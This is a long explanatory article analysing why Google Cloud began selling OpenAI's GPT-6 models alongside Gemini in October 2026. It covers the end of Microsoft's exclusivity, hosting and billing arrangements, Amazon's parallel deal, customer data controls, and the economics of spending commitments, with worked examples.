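# Why Google Cloud sells OpenAI's models alongside Gemini

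## Model Garden and what was agreed in October 2026

Google Cloud is the Google division that rents computing, storage, software and AI models to organisations. On 21 October 2026 it began offering some of its business customers three models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The models appear in Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models, where Google also sells Gemini, its own family of models. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models do much the same work, including writing software, drafting documents and carrying out tasks on a computer, so a customer who picks GPT-6 from the catalogue for a task is choosing it over Gemini.

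Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, said Google wants customers to have a broad selection so that each job gets the right model at a lower cost, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026). He had said much the same almost three years earlier in Axios' *Google Cloud CEO on Gemini's value for businesses* (2023): "I think customers want choice." He is very likely right about the customers, but his answer leaves out what Google gains. Fried (2026) wrote in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that the deal may bring Google business that would otherwise go to other cloud providers. The strength of that commercial reason depends a great deal on who runs the models and who keeps the money, and the October announcements gave little detail on either.

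### How a customer buys a model

A cloud provider rents out the computers and software in its data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three major cloud businesses in the United States, and the industry calls companies of that size hyperscalers. A bank, for example, can use Google Cloud to store its records, run its software and send questions to an AI model.

OpenAI's new entries in the catalogue are frontier models, among the most capable available at the time. A developer first builds a model by training it, and then somebody has to run it to answer requests, which engineers call inference. Few customers want to handle inference themselves, so most use a managed API. The customer's program sends a request over the network, and the operator's machines run the model and return the answer, so the customer doesn't have to rent or maintain any machines for inference.

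Payment usually goes by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Operators charge one rate for the tokens a customer sends and a higher rate for the tokens the model writes. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*, a listing from a company that resells access to many models, gives $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million tokens written for OpenAI's most capable model in the Google deal. Suppose a law firm sends a contract of 20,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 1,000. The contract costs 20 cents to send and the summary 5 cents to write, so the firm pays 25 cents. If it does this 100,000 times a month, the bill is $25,000. (The volumes are invented. The rates are Vercel's, and Google may charge something else.)

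Google Cloud Marketplace is a store where other companies sell their products to Google Cloud customers, and the charges appear on the customer's ordinary Google Cloud invoice. A spending commitment is a contract in which a customer promises to spend a minimum sum with a cloud provider over a set period, usually in return for a discount. A purchase that counts towards that minimum "draws down" the commitment. When a Marketplace purchase draws down a commitment, the customer pays another company with money it had already promised to Google.

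### How competitors' models entered the catalogue

Google has sold other companies' models for longer than it has sold Gemini. In August 2023, at its cloud conference in San Francisco, it added Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 to its Model Garden catalogue. The Decoder reported that the catalogue would hold more than 100 models. Google's own language models at the time were the PaLM family. Axios reported that Gemini Pro became available to business customers that December, while Google was still testing the stronger Gemini Ultra with a selected group.

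Amazon and Microsoft offered models from several developers before Google did, and both were ahead of it in the cloud market. Data Center Knowledge's *Google To Add AI Models From Meta, Anthropic to Its Cloud Platform* took the 2023 additions as a sign that Google had become more willing to work with other AI companies to win market share from its competitors. Fried gave a similar reason for the OpenAI deal three years later.

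The 2023 catalogue did not include GPT. Microsoft was the only large cloud provider with access to OpenAI's models, and Google likewise kept PaLM for its own customers. Microsoft's exclusivity ended in April 2026, but Google still appears to keep its models off competing clouds. In *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*, Google's monthly summary of its own news, Morange describes Google Cloud as the only hyperscaler with all three of the leading closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the working files private. Digital Matters, a technology site, names the three as Gemini, Claude and GPT. Amazon also sells Claude and GPT, so the claim can be true only if Amazon does not sell Gemini.

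The catalogue grew steadily between 2023 and 2026 and came to include models from the French company Mistral. In 2025 Google added gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make up the models and run them. Their licence permits commercial use, so Google could offer them without the kind of agreement that GPT-6 required. OpenAI therefore already had models on the platform before October 2026, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) points out. The closed OpenAI models that compete with Gemini at the top of the market first appeared there that month.

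Until April 2026, customers reached Model Garden through Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for using models and building software on them. Google then folded Vertex AI into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which it designed for building and running agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The new name can mislead because "Gemini" now refers to both a family of models and a set of products. A customer can use Claude or GPT inside a product with Gemini in its name without using a Gemini model.

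Google Cloud kept adding other developers' frontier models to the renamed platform. It offered Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to selected customers in a private preview, as it later did with OpenAI's models. It added Claude Fable 5, open to all customers, in June and Elon Musk's Grok 4.6 in August. By October the catalogue held more than 200 models. That total overstates the direct competition with Gemini, because the catalogue also includes small specialised models for jobs such as translation, according to ServerNews' *В Google Cloud появятся новейшие ИИ-модели OpenAI* (2026).

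Given the record, the OpenAI deal looks like less of a policy change than the headlines suggested. Kurian had told Reuters in an earlier interview that the platform welcomes any model developers like, according to *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*, a Reuters report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. OpenAI does differ from Anthropic as a partner, because Google holds a stake in Anthropic and so selling Claude helps a company it has invested in. Google has no stake in OpenAI, which competes with it in search as well as in AI models.

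### Who runs a model that Google sells

Two models listed side by side in Model Garden can be offered under quite different arrangements. The differences matter because the company that runs a model has to supply the machines and handles the customer's data.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What the customer pays for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's own model | Google | Tokens | Gemini 4 Argon |
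| Partner's model as a managed API from Google | Google | Tokens or reserved capacity | Google-managed Claude |
| Partner's service on Google's bill | The partner | Use of the partner's API | Anthropic-managed Claude |
| Open weights | The customer, on machines it rents from Google | Machine time | Self-deployed gpt-oss |

Claude is the most useful example because Google sells it in two of these ways. In the older one, a customer's program sends requests to an address on Google's platform, and Google's machines run the model. Google Cloud sells extras with this service, much as it might for its own models. For example, a customer who expects heavy demand can reserve capacity at a fixed cost or submit a large batch of requests together.

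Anthropic made the newer version generally available on 22 October 2026, one day after the OpenAI announcement. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) describes how it works. The customer subscribes through Google Cloud Marketplace and signs in with Google Cloud credentials instead of a separate key from Anthropic. Anthropic runs the service, processes the data and offers every feature of its own Claude API. Google bills the customer, and the spending counts toward the customer's commitment. The two versions may look almost the same in the customer's accounts, but Google operates the model in the older one, while its role in the newer one is closer to that of a retailer.

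With open weights, the customer does most of the work. It chooses a model in the catalogue, rents suitable machines and sets up a private address for its programs to send requests to. Google supplies a software package so that the customer's engineers do not have to assemble one. *Announcing support for the Inkling model family on Google Cloud* explains the package for a set of models that arrived in July 2026. The customer pays for the machines even when they are idle, rather than paying by the token, so Google provides a setting that shuts them down when no requests come in.

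Customers can use gpt-oss through a managed API or deploy it themselves, according to Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* documentation. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and comes close to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, on reasoning tests. It is a long way behind GPT-6, so having gpt-oss in the catalogue did not give Google's customers what they could get from OpenAI directly.

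### The terms of 21 October

Google and OpenAI published overlapping announcements, but Google's has more detail about the product. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) and Digital Matters closely follow Google's version.

The deal began with three models. GPT-6 Astra is for the hardest work, such as demanding coding, research and operating a computer. Google describes GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a lower cost. GPT-6 Luna is a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks. The version numbers do not match because, as Digital Matters notes, OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, leaving the older GPT-6 Astra as the top model on offer.

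Access started as a private preview, an early release open only to selected customers. EconoTimes reports that approved customers may use the models for development and internal testing but not in production. For example, a bank in the preview could try GPT-6 Astra on its own loan files but could not use it to run the chat window on its public website. OpenAI said that general availability, when any customer can buy access, would follow "in the coming weeks", but gave no date.

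Customers in the preview can reach the models by writing programs that call Google Cloud's APIs or by using Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Codex runs on the developer's own computer but relies on a model hosted elsewhere to determine its next step. Under the deal, developers can set Codex to send its requests for OpenAI's models to Google Cloud, which processes them, as Pogorelec describes.

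Customers buy OpenAI's models through Google Cloud Marketplace. The charges appear on their Google Cloud invoice and count towards both their existing spending commitments and Google's Flexible Savings Plans, which are newer and narrower. FinOps Weekly's *GCP Updates 2026-08-27* (2026), a trade newsletter's digest of Google Cloud news, describes these plans as monthly promises to spend a certain sum in return for cheaper tokens. The plans apply across model developers, so a customer keeps the discount when moving work from Gemini to GPT. Google could easily have used them to nudge customers back to its own models.

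Google also promised that a customer's prompts and the model's answers will stay within boundaries the customer sets, and that nobody will use them to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The OpenAI models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure behind isolated gateways, with Google's usual access controls and activity logs. Two protections were still to come: zero data retention, under which the operator keeps no copy of a request after answering it, and Confidential Compute, which protects data while a machine is processing it. A hospital or bank with strict rules might well wait for both, so the preview was of limited use to some of the customers OpenAI's announcement was mainly aimed at.

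Under the last part of the deal, OpenAI's models are to appear in Google's own products, including Google Antigravity, its environment for writing software with agents. OpenAI also names the Gemini Agent, while Google refers to "Gemini for business". Neither company gave a date. This goes further than listing the models in a catalogue for engineers to choose from, because Antigravity and the Gemini agent are finished products that Google built and sells under its own name. Google had already taken the same step with Anthropic, since Morange lists two Claude models among the October additions to Antigravity.

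The deal also made OpenAI a supplier to Google, where it was already a customer. KSL reports that Google agreed in 2025 to provide OpenAI with computing capacity, and EconoTimes relays a CNBC report that OpenAI used Google Cloud that year to run ChatGPT and its own API. OpenAI paid Google under that arrangement and sold to its users itself, whereas under the new deal Google's customers buy OpenAI's models through Google. OpenAI says Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner.

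### What the companies did not publish

The announcements do not give prices for any of the three models, the regions in which Google will run them, or the split of revenue between Google and OpenAI. KSL notes that cloud providers usually take a cut of sales on their platforms, so Google presumably does so here. The size of that cut is unknown, so any estimate of Google's gain depends on a guess about it. Digital Matters found that neither company says whether customers can spend promotional or nonprofit credits on the models, which will matter to start-ups and charities.

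Neither company says whose engineers keep the models running from day to day and fix them when they fail. What Google has published suggests an arrangement like the one for Google-managed Claude. Customers call Google's APIs, the models run on dedicated Google infrastructure, and Google makes the promises about data in its own name. With Anthropic-managed Claude, Anthropic is openly the company that processes the data. The use of Marketplace doesn't show which arrangement applies, because Anthropic-managed Claude goes through Marketplace too. Google most likely runs the machines, perhaps with OpenAI's engineers involved behind the gateways, but this is an inference.

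Amazon's customers knew much more by then. Amazon had opened a limited preview of OpenAI models on Bedrock, its counterpart to Model Garden, on 28 April 2026. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the full release of Astra in September, a month before Google's preview began. For requests that use the model's long context window, which holds about a million tokens, AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $20 to $22 per million tokens sent and $75 to $82.50 per million tokens written. The lower prices apply to requests that Amazon may route anywhere in the world. The same documentation lists the addresses customers should use, one of which exists only in Oregon.

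In late October, a company that wanted GPT-6 Astra in a live product, billed through a large cloud provider, could buy it from Amazon but not yet from Google. This lends some support to Fried's suggestion about business going elsewhere, since Google Cloud customers in a hurry had an alternative, but it doesn't show how many of them took it.

The firm evidence on the deal's status ends in October. A Digital Matters article published on 29 October, with facts as of 22 October, reported that the models were still in private preview and had no published prices. Google's summary of the month records the launch but does not mention a general release. As of early December 2026, it remains unconfirmed whether general availability has begun, whether Google has published prices, and whether newer OpenAI models such as GPT-6.2 have joined the catalogue. Because the preview barred production use, Google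 can hardly have earned much from it in those first weeks, and any estimate of the deal's value to Google is a forecast.

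## How OpenAI became free to sell through Google, and why it wanted to

Google could not sell GPT models in Model Garden until late April 2026, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reserved that kind of sale for Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI and Microsoft revised the contract at least three times between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and only the last revision lifted this restriction.

### What Microsoft's exclusivity covered

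A licence is permission to use something that someone else owns, such as a patent or software. It is exclusive if the owner promises not to give anyone else the same permission. The owner can usually charge more for an exclusive licence, but has to turn other buyers away.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion, under an agreement that also made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the companies dropped that exclusivity in January 2025, which left OpenAI freer to rent machines elsewhere. Microsoft kept two other exclusive rights, which OpenAI confirmed that October in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025). It had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, which let it build the models into its own products. It also had "Azure API exclusivity",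 which barred cloud providers other than Microsoft's Azure from offering their customers API access to OpenAI's closed models.

Both rights were to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Nobody could say when that would happen, so Google couldn't know when the rights would end.

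The exceptions were narrow. OpenAI could offer products other than APIs on any cloud, give US national security agencies API access on any cloud, and release open-weight models. If it developed an API product together with another company, that product had to stay on Azure. Model Garden sells closed models mainly as API access, so GPT fell on the wrong side of the line even though gpt-oss did not. (OpenAI reportedly ran some of its own API on rented Google machines in 2025. The exclusivity was presumably stricter about who could sell access than about whose machines answered the requests.)

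### The new terms of 27 April 2026

A deal with Amazon created the pressure to change OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. GeekWire reported that in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, alongside a cloud contract worth more than $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also planned to offer its models on Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In April Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in a memo to staff that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". The Microsoft contract changed about two weeks later.

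OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft published the same list.

| Term | October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI, running to 2032 | Non-exclusive, running to 2032 |
| API access through a cloud provider | Azure only until AGI, with narrow exceptions | Any cloud |
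| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner. New OpenAI products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need. Microsoft also kept its stake in OpenAI, roughly 27 percent in October 2025, so it gains a little from anything that makes OpenAI more valuable, including sales through Google.

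Microsoft probably also gains more directly, through its share of OpenAI's revenue. Before the revision, that share extended to revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, GeekWire reported, and neither company has announced an end to that. Neither company published the percentage or the cap on payments, but a source told CNBC that OpenAI pays 20 percent, according to Quartz (2026), and The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to Outlook Business. If both figures are right, the payments stop once OpenAI has taken in $190 billion of the revenue they apply to.

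Suppose a customer spends $100 on GPT-6 through Google, and Google passes $80 (an invented figure) to OpenAI. If Microsoft takes 20 percent of what OpenAI receives, it gets $16 and OpenAI keeps $64. Google would then be indirectly sending money to one of its two main cloud competitors. The cap on payments to Microsoft makes this arrangement less costly for OpenAI than it looks. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap before the end of 2030 anyway, selling more through Google makes it pay Microsoft sooner but doesn't increase the total.

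After 27 April, the Microsoft contract no longer prevented a deal with Google. Amazon opened its preview the next day, but Google took almost six months longer. Neither Google nor OpenAI has explained the gap, though Amazon had signed its agreement in February, which gave it two months to prepare.

### Why OpenAI wanted the deal

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said the partnership would help make its models and Codex "available where customers are already building", in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden*. The implied argument is that large companies prefer to buy AI through the cloud they already use, that OpenAI lacked a way to sell to those on Google Cloud, and that selling through a competitor's cloud is better than losing the sale.

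The claim about how large companies buy is well supported, at least by how sellers behave. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, told Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*, that cloud providers are attractive because they have "massive loyal customer bases" and large "remaining performance obligations". These obligations are sales under contract that the provider has yet to deliver, so customers have already set aside the money. OpenAI took the same approach with Oracle in June, when OpenAI (2026) offered Oracle's cloud customers its models "without creating a new purchasing path". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that companies putting AI into production want it near their other workloads and data, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also said that 85 percent of the world's IT spending still goes on computing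 that companies run on their own premises, so many firms have only part of their business in the cloud.

Google Cloud customers could already buy GPT from OpenAI directly or through Azure. Fried described the benefit to customers as no longer having to set up a separate relationship with OpenAI. How much this convenience is worth to OpenAI depends on how many customers were put off by needing that relationship. Kapase spoke of "pent-up demand" among Google's customers. In the same interview, published on 20 November, she said OpenAI was only starting with Google, "with a few pilots with a few customers". Demand is hard to judge while a preview keeps most buyers out, but use was clearly still small a month after the announcement.

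A sale through Google obviously beats no sale. The trouble is that some of the customers would have bought from OpenAI directly. Suppose again that Google keeps 20 percent, and that $30 of every $100 spent on GPT through Google would otherwise have gone straight to OpenAI. OpenAI gives up $30 and receives $80, so it is $50 better off. At that rate it loses from the deal only if more than $80 of every $100 would have reached it anyway. Microsoft's share doesn't move the break-even point if it takes the same fraction of both sums. (The example ignores the cost of running the models, which would help OpenAI further if Google bears it.)

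OpenAI probably meets that threshold, though perhaps only narrowly at first. Customers who already pay OpenAI directly and have unspent commitments to Google have the strongest reason to switch to buying through Google. They can move their existing use of GPT onto their Google bill immediately, whereas a company new to OpenAI has to test the models and build something with them first. Early sales through Google could therefore overstate how much new business OpenAI is gaining.

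OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic. Google and Amazon had both sold Claude for years, and by April GeekWire was describing it as the popular favourite for business applications and software development. Google and Amazon customers who wanted a good frontier model without the trouble of adding another supplier could choose Claude, and OpenAI lost each of those sales to its closest competitor.

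### What OpenAI gives up

OpenAI most likely gives up part of the price. When the GPT-5.6 models reached Bedrock in July, Amazon (2026) priced them at the rates OpenAI charges its own customers, so Amazon's cut, whatever it is, presumably came out of OpenAI's revenue. Google may well price the models the same way.

OpenAI also loses some contact with the customer. On Bedrock, customers can sign in to Codex with their Amazon credentials, Amazon processes the requests, and using GPT-6 Astra does not require sharing data with OpenAI. That appeals to a bank, but OpenAI learns less about how the bank uses the model and has fewer chances to sell it other products. OpenAI has been trying to regain some of this contact. In November it put ChatGPT Enterprise, its chat product for companies, on Amazon's marketplace, but it still provides the product directly to the customer. In December it announced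 a joint programme with Amazon to give customers engineering support, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026).

Fried points out that distribution alone isn't enough, because OpenAI still has to persuade businesses to choose its models over Google's and Anthropic's, which are often sold on the same platform. A developer on Google Cloud can give the same task to Gemini, Claude and GPT and keep whichever does it best for the money.

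This is right, but it isn't much of a reason for OpenAI to stay away. Customers compare models wherever they buy them, and if GPT were missing from the catalogue, many of them would compare Gemini with Claude. OpenAI has more reason to be there if companies use several models at once. Shub Bhowmick, who heads the consultancy Tredence, told Haranas that developers want combinations of models and "model routing", meaning software that sends each task to a suitable model. (Tredence is a partner of both OpenAI and Google Cloud, so Bhowmick has an interest in the deal going well.) Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports that Jassy expects most customers to use multiple models, many of them within a single application. A routing system limited to one cloud's catalogue can't pick a model that isn't in it. Being listed gets OpenAI's models considered, but they still have to compete on quality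 and price.

### How the same plan went at Amazon

We can check this explanation against Amazon, where OpenAI made nearly the same move six months earlier. On 28 April, in *OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents come to AWS*, OpenAI (2026) announced a limited preview on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Customers in the preview could use OpenAI's models on Bedrock, including GPT-5.5, then its best. They could also run Codex on models served by Bedrock and try Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for building agents that keep track of long tasks. Eligible customers could count their spending towards existing commitments, as they later could with Google.

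Amazon released GPT-5.5 and Codex more widely in June, added the GPT-5.6 models in July and two cybersecurity models in August, and had GPT-6 Astra on general sale by 8 September. The first move from preview to wider release took between five and nine weeks. At that pace, Google's general release would have come between late November and late December, so its preview was not unusually slow as of early December.

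Before any of this, Dresser had called demand for the Amazon offering "frankly staggering" and said OpenAI was working to make it a "scaled distribution channel", as Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reported. But she was describing enquiries, when customers could not yet use the models on Bedrock. Fried found in October that neither company had given a figure for the extra business that followed. Amazon does publish figures for Bedrock as a whole. Those below come from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and from Amazon's results published in July (Amazon, 2026) and October (Amazon, 2026).

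| Quarter of 2026 | Growth of AWS revenue over a year | What Amazon reported about Bedrock | OpenAI's frontier models on Bedrock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | 28% | Spending up 170% on the previous quarter | None |
| April to June | 37% | More spending than in all earlier quarters combined | Preview from 28 April, wider release in June |
| July to September | 39% | Tokens up nearly 17-fold in a year, Fortune 500 spending nearly sevenfold | GPT-5.6 from July, GPT-6 Astra from September |

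The timing gives little support for crediting OpenAI with some of this growth. Spending on Bedrock had nearly tripled in a single quarter before OpenAI's frontier models arrived. AWS's growth rate rose most between the first and second quarters, when most customers had access to those models for at most a month. Bedrock also added new Claude models and Grok during the same period, and the figures combine all developers, so they don't show how much OpenAI contributed to Bedrock's growth.

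On 1 December OpenAI (2026) said in *OpenAI and AWS expand partnership at re:Invent* that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" in less than six months on Bedrock. (It must be counting from June, since the preview began seven months earlier.) OpenAI gave no figures and did not define growth. If it means percentage growth, a newcomer can easily come first, because going from $1 million a month to $10 million is a tenfold rise, while an established developer that goes from $500 million to $1 billion has only doubled. If it means that no other developer's models sold as well in their first six months on Bedrock, that would be impressive, because the comparison would include Claude.

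OpenAI's own spending is more informative. It is paying for up to $25 million in AWS credits to get organisations in essential services using its cybersecurity models on Bedrock, enough to give 500 eligible customers $50,000 each. Newsroom America also names JPMorgan Chase as a customer using the models there to attack its own systems and find weaknesses. OpenAI knows what it earns through Amazon, though outsiders don't, and after several months of sales it was adding products and paying to bring in more customers, which suggests that it thinks the channel is worth having.

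Some of that enthusiasm may be specific to Amazon, which is investing $50 billion in OpenAI, while Google has no stake. Amazon also has less to lose from selling OpenAI's models, because its own models do not compete at the top of the market as Gemini does.

### Microsoft and Claude

Microsoft is a closer comparison on that last point. In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that Microsoft would sell Claude through Foundry, its counterpart to Model Garden. Microsoft then owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and relied on it as its main supplier of frontier models. Three weeks before the announcement, Microsoft's revised contract with OpenAI had confirmed that Microsoft could pursue AGI with other partners.

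Since April 2026 Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of its revenue, while it presumably passes a good part of the price of Claude to Anthropic. Microsoft therefore probably keeps less when an Azure customer picks Claude over GPT, much as Google keeps less when a Google Cloud customer picks GPT over Gemini. But Microsoft got more than sales commissions for offering Claude. In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft's decision to sell Claude is therefore weak evidence that selling a competitor's model is profitable on its own.

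## Why customers want to buy OpenAI's models through Google

Google's public reason for the deal is customer choice, as in Kurian's statement about finding the right model for each job. Pogorelec reports that Michael Gerstenhaber, the Google Cloud vice president in charge of product management for Gemini, said companies can move between models based on quality, speed and cost.

The argument rests on four claims: no model is best at every task, companies use several, they prefer one supplier with one invoice and one set of controls, and a cloud without a model its customers want will lose business. The first three explain why customers would welcome GPT on Google Cloud, but only the last gives Google its own reason to sell it.

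### Several models from several developers

Pogorelec gives the example of a customer-service assistant that uses a fast, cheap model to sort incoming messages and a more capable one to look into complicated complaints. This can save a lot of money. Suppose a company handles a billion tokens of messages a month, at invented prices of $10 per million tokens for the capable model and 50 cents for the cheap one. Sending everything to the capable model costs $10,000. Sending it only the hardest tenth costs $1,000, plus $450 for the cheap model to handle the rest, for a total of $1,450.

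This is a good reason to use more than one model, but they could all be Gemini models, since Google sells both fast and powerful versions. The customer needs GPT as well only if different developers' models are better at different things, or if the leading developer changes often enough to make relying on one risky.

Google's customers saw that risk in the summer of 2026. In late August, Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that in July Gemini 4 had still been in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Google released cheaper Flash models in the meantime, and Gemini 4 has since gone on sale. But for some months, customers who wanted the strongest model had good reason to look beyond Gemini. OpenAI also had trouble when it pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company that can switch developers doesn't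 have to wait for either one.

It is harder to establish how many companies use models from several developers, because most of the people who say that many do are selling those models. Jassy and Bhowmick, for example, both benefit if this is true. The cloud providers have at least acted on this belief by adding competitors' models to their catalogues for years. A better measure would be the share of Google Cloud's AI customers who pay for models from two or more developers, which Google could calculate from its invoices.

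Switching also takes more work than Gerstenhaber's description suggests. Instructions that an engineer has tuned for Gemini may work less well with GPT, and the company has to test the new model on its own tasks before trusting it. Buying through Google doesn't remove that work, but it spares the company a second contract and a second bill. It also suits Google to have customers' AI work in one place. Two days after the OpenAI announcement, Gerstenhaber wrote in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (2026) that a second way of buying Claude would help customers "consolidate AI workloads on Google Cloud".

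### Data that is already on Google Cloud

Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that many Google Cloud customers want access to OpenAI's models without moving their data. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, had said much the same about Amazon's customers in April.

The cost of sending data over the network is usually a small part of the problem. A program that calls OpenAI directly sends only the text the model needs for each request, not the company's whole archive. In the earlier example, a law firm sends contracts of 20,000 tokens each. Each contract is about 80 kilobytes of plain text, so a million of them come to 80 gigabytes. If Google charged 10 cents per gigabyte for data leaving its cloud (an assumed rate), the transfer would cost $8, while the tokens would cost $250,000. Copying the whole archive to another cloud so that an agent can search it there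 takes more work, and leaves the firm with two copies to pay for and keep synchronized.

Customers are more likely to worry about losing the controls they have set up around their data. An insurer might keep medical claims on Google Cloud, for example, with access controls that let only claims staff open the files and an audit log that records who opened what and when. It may also use VPC Service Controls, a Google feature that blocks data from leaving a boundary around chosen projects. If the insurer sends a claim directly to OpenAI, the file leaves that boundary. The security team has to approve an exception, the lawyers have to agree terms with OpenAI, and someone has to combine two sets of logs when a regulator asks who saw the claim.

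Buying through Google avoids most of this. Digital Matters reports that VPC Service Controls and Google's unified audit logging cover the OpenAI models. OpenAI made a similar pitch in its own announcement, singling out regulated industries' need to control who can see sensitive data.

Box, which stores and manages documents for other companies, is one customer with this need. Yashodha Bhavnani, its vice president of AI products, said the deal would let Box offer OpenAI's models "alongside Google Cloud's security and compliance capabilities", according to Pogorelec. This is easy to believe, because Box has to satisfy its own customers about where their documents go. But Bhavnani was supporting a launch and describing what Box would be able to do later. She did not suggest that Box would have moved work away from Google without the deal.

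The protections were also incomplete at launch because zero data retention and Confidential Compute were planned but not yet available. An insurer whose rules forbid the operator from keeping a copy of a medical claim had to wait, regardless of the boundary around the request.

These reasons don't easily explain Google's decision. Customers who won't move their data can't easily leave Google Cloud either, so Google may have lost little business by not offering GPT. Many would have settled for Gemini or Claude, which Google already sold.

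Google had more to lose on new projects, especially at companies that keep data on two clouds. A retailer with its sales records on Google Cloud and its stock records on Amazon could build a purchasing agent on either. If the retailer wants GPT and only Amazon offers it, it will probably build the agent there and buy the necessary storage and databases from Amazon too. Leone expects that once every cloud has the top models, the advantage will go to whoever does best with "a company's data, governance, and costs". If he is right, offering GPT mainly keeps Google from losing such projects at the start, and Google still has to win them on other grounds.

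### Spending a commitment on GPT

An existing spending commitment to Google can be an even stronger reason to buy there. Companies make large commitments to get large discounts. The *Google Redlines Buyer Guide 2026* (2026) from Redress Compliance, a firm that advises companies on software contracts, puts the usual discount on a three-year, $10 million commitment at 28 to 35 percent. A company that has committed more than it needs will look for something useful to spend the rest on.

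Suppose a hypothetical firm has promised to spend $100 million with Google over the life of a contract, and must pay the full amount even if it uses less. It will use only $80 million of Google's services, and it also wants $15 million of GPT. If it buys GPT from another cloud, its total bill is $115 million. If it buys GPT through Google, the spending that counts towards its commitment rises to $95 million. That is still less than it promised, so its total bill stays at $100 million and it pays nothing extra for GPT.

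Google is worse off for the time being. It receives $100 million either way, but now it owes OpenAI a share of the $15 million. If that share is 80 percent, as in the earlier examples, Google pays OpenAI $12 million it would otherwise have kept. The result is different when a firm doesn't have to pay for unused services or would have used the full $100 million anyway.

| Firm that promised $100m and wants $15m of GPT | Total bill with GPT from another cloud | Total bill with GPT through Google | Change in Google's receipts | Change after Google pays OpenAI |
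| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses $80m and must pay for the rest | $115m | $100m | None | −$12m |
| Uses $80m, and Google waives the rest | $95m | $95m | +$15m | +$3m |
| Uses the full $100m anyway | $115m | $115m | +$15m | +$3m |

(The last column ignores the cost of running the models.) The customers who gain most from buying GPT through Google therefore bring Google no new money. A firm that will use its full $100 million anyway saves nothing through draw-down. It may still like a single invoice, and it can cite the extra spending when it negotiates its next discount.

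Google can gain from the firm that has money to spare only when the contract is renewed. If the firm used $80 million without GPT, it will probably promise about that much next time, whereas if it used $95 million with GPT, it might promise that. The extra $15 million is all spending on GPT, and Google keeps only $3 million of it. Google would therefore need four more contracts of the same kind to recover its $12 million. It recovers the money sooner if the firm's GPT projects also use Google's storage and databases, or if the firm would otherwise have taken part of its $80 million elsewhere.

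The firm might also have found another use for its spare $20 million. Before the deal, it could have spent some of that money on Gemini at no extra cost, while buying GPT from another cloud would have cost another $15 million. Unspent commitments gave Gemini a considerable price advantage over GPT, which Google gave up by letting customers spend those commitments on either model.

### Shortfalls and limits on draw-down

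The example depends on whether Google collects the unspent part of a commitment, known as the shortfall. Redress Compliance says Google normally invoices all of it, but that customers who raise this early can often get better terms. It has seen two contracts signed in the same quarter with very different terms: one customer owed cash for every unspent dollar, while the other had an automatic right to reduce its commitment to what it had used.

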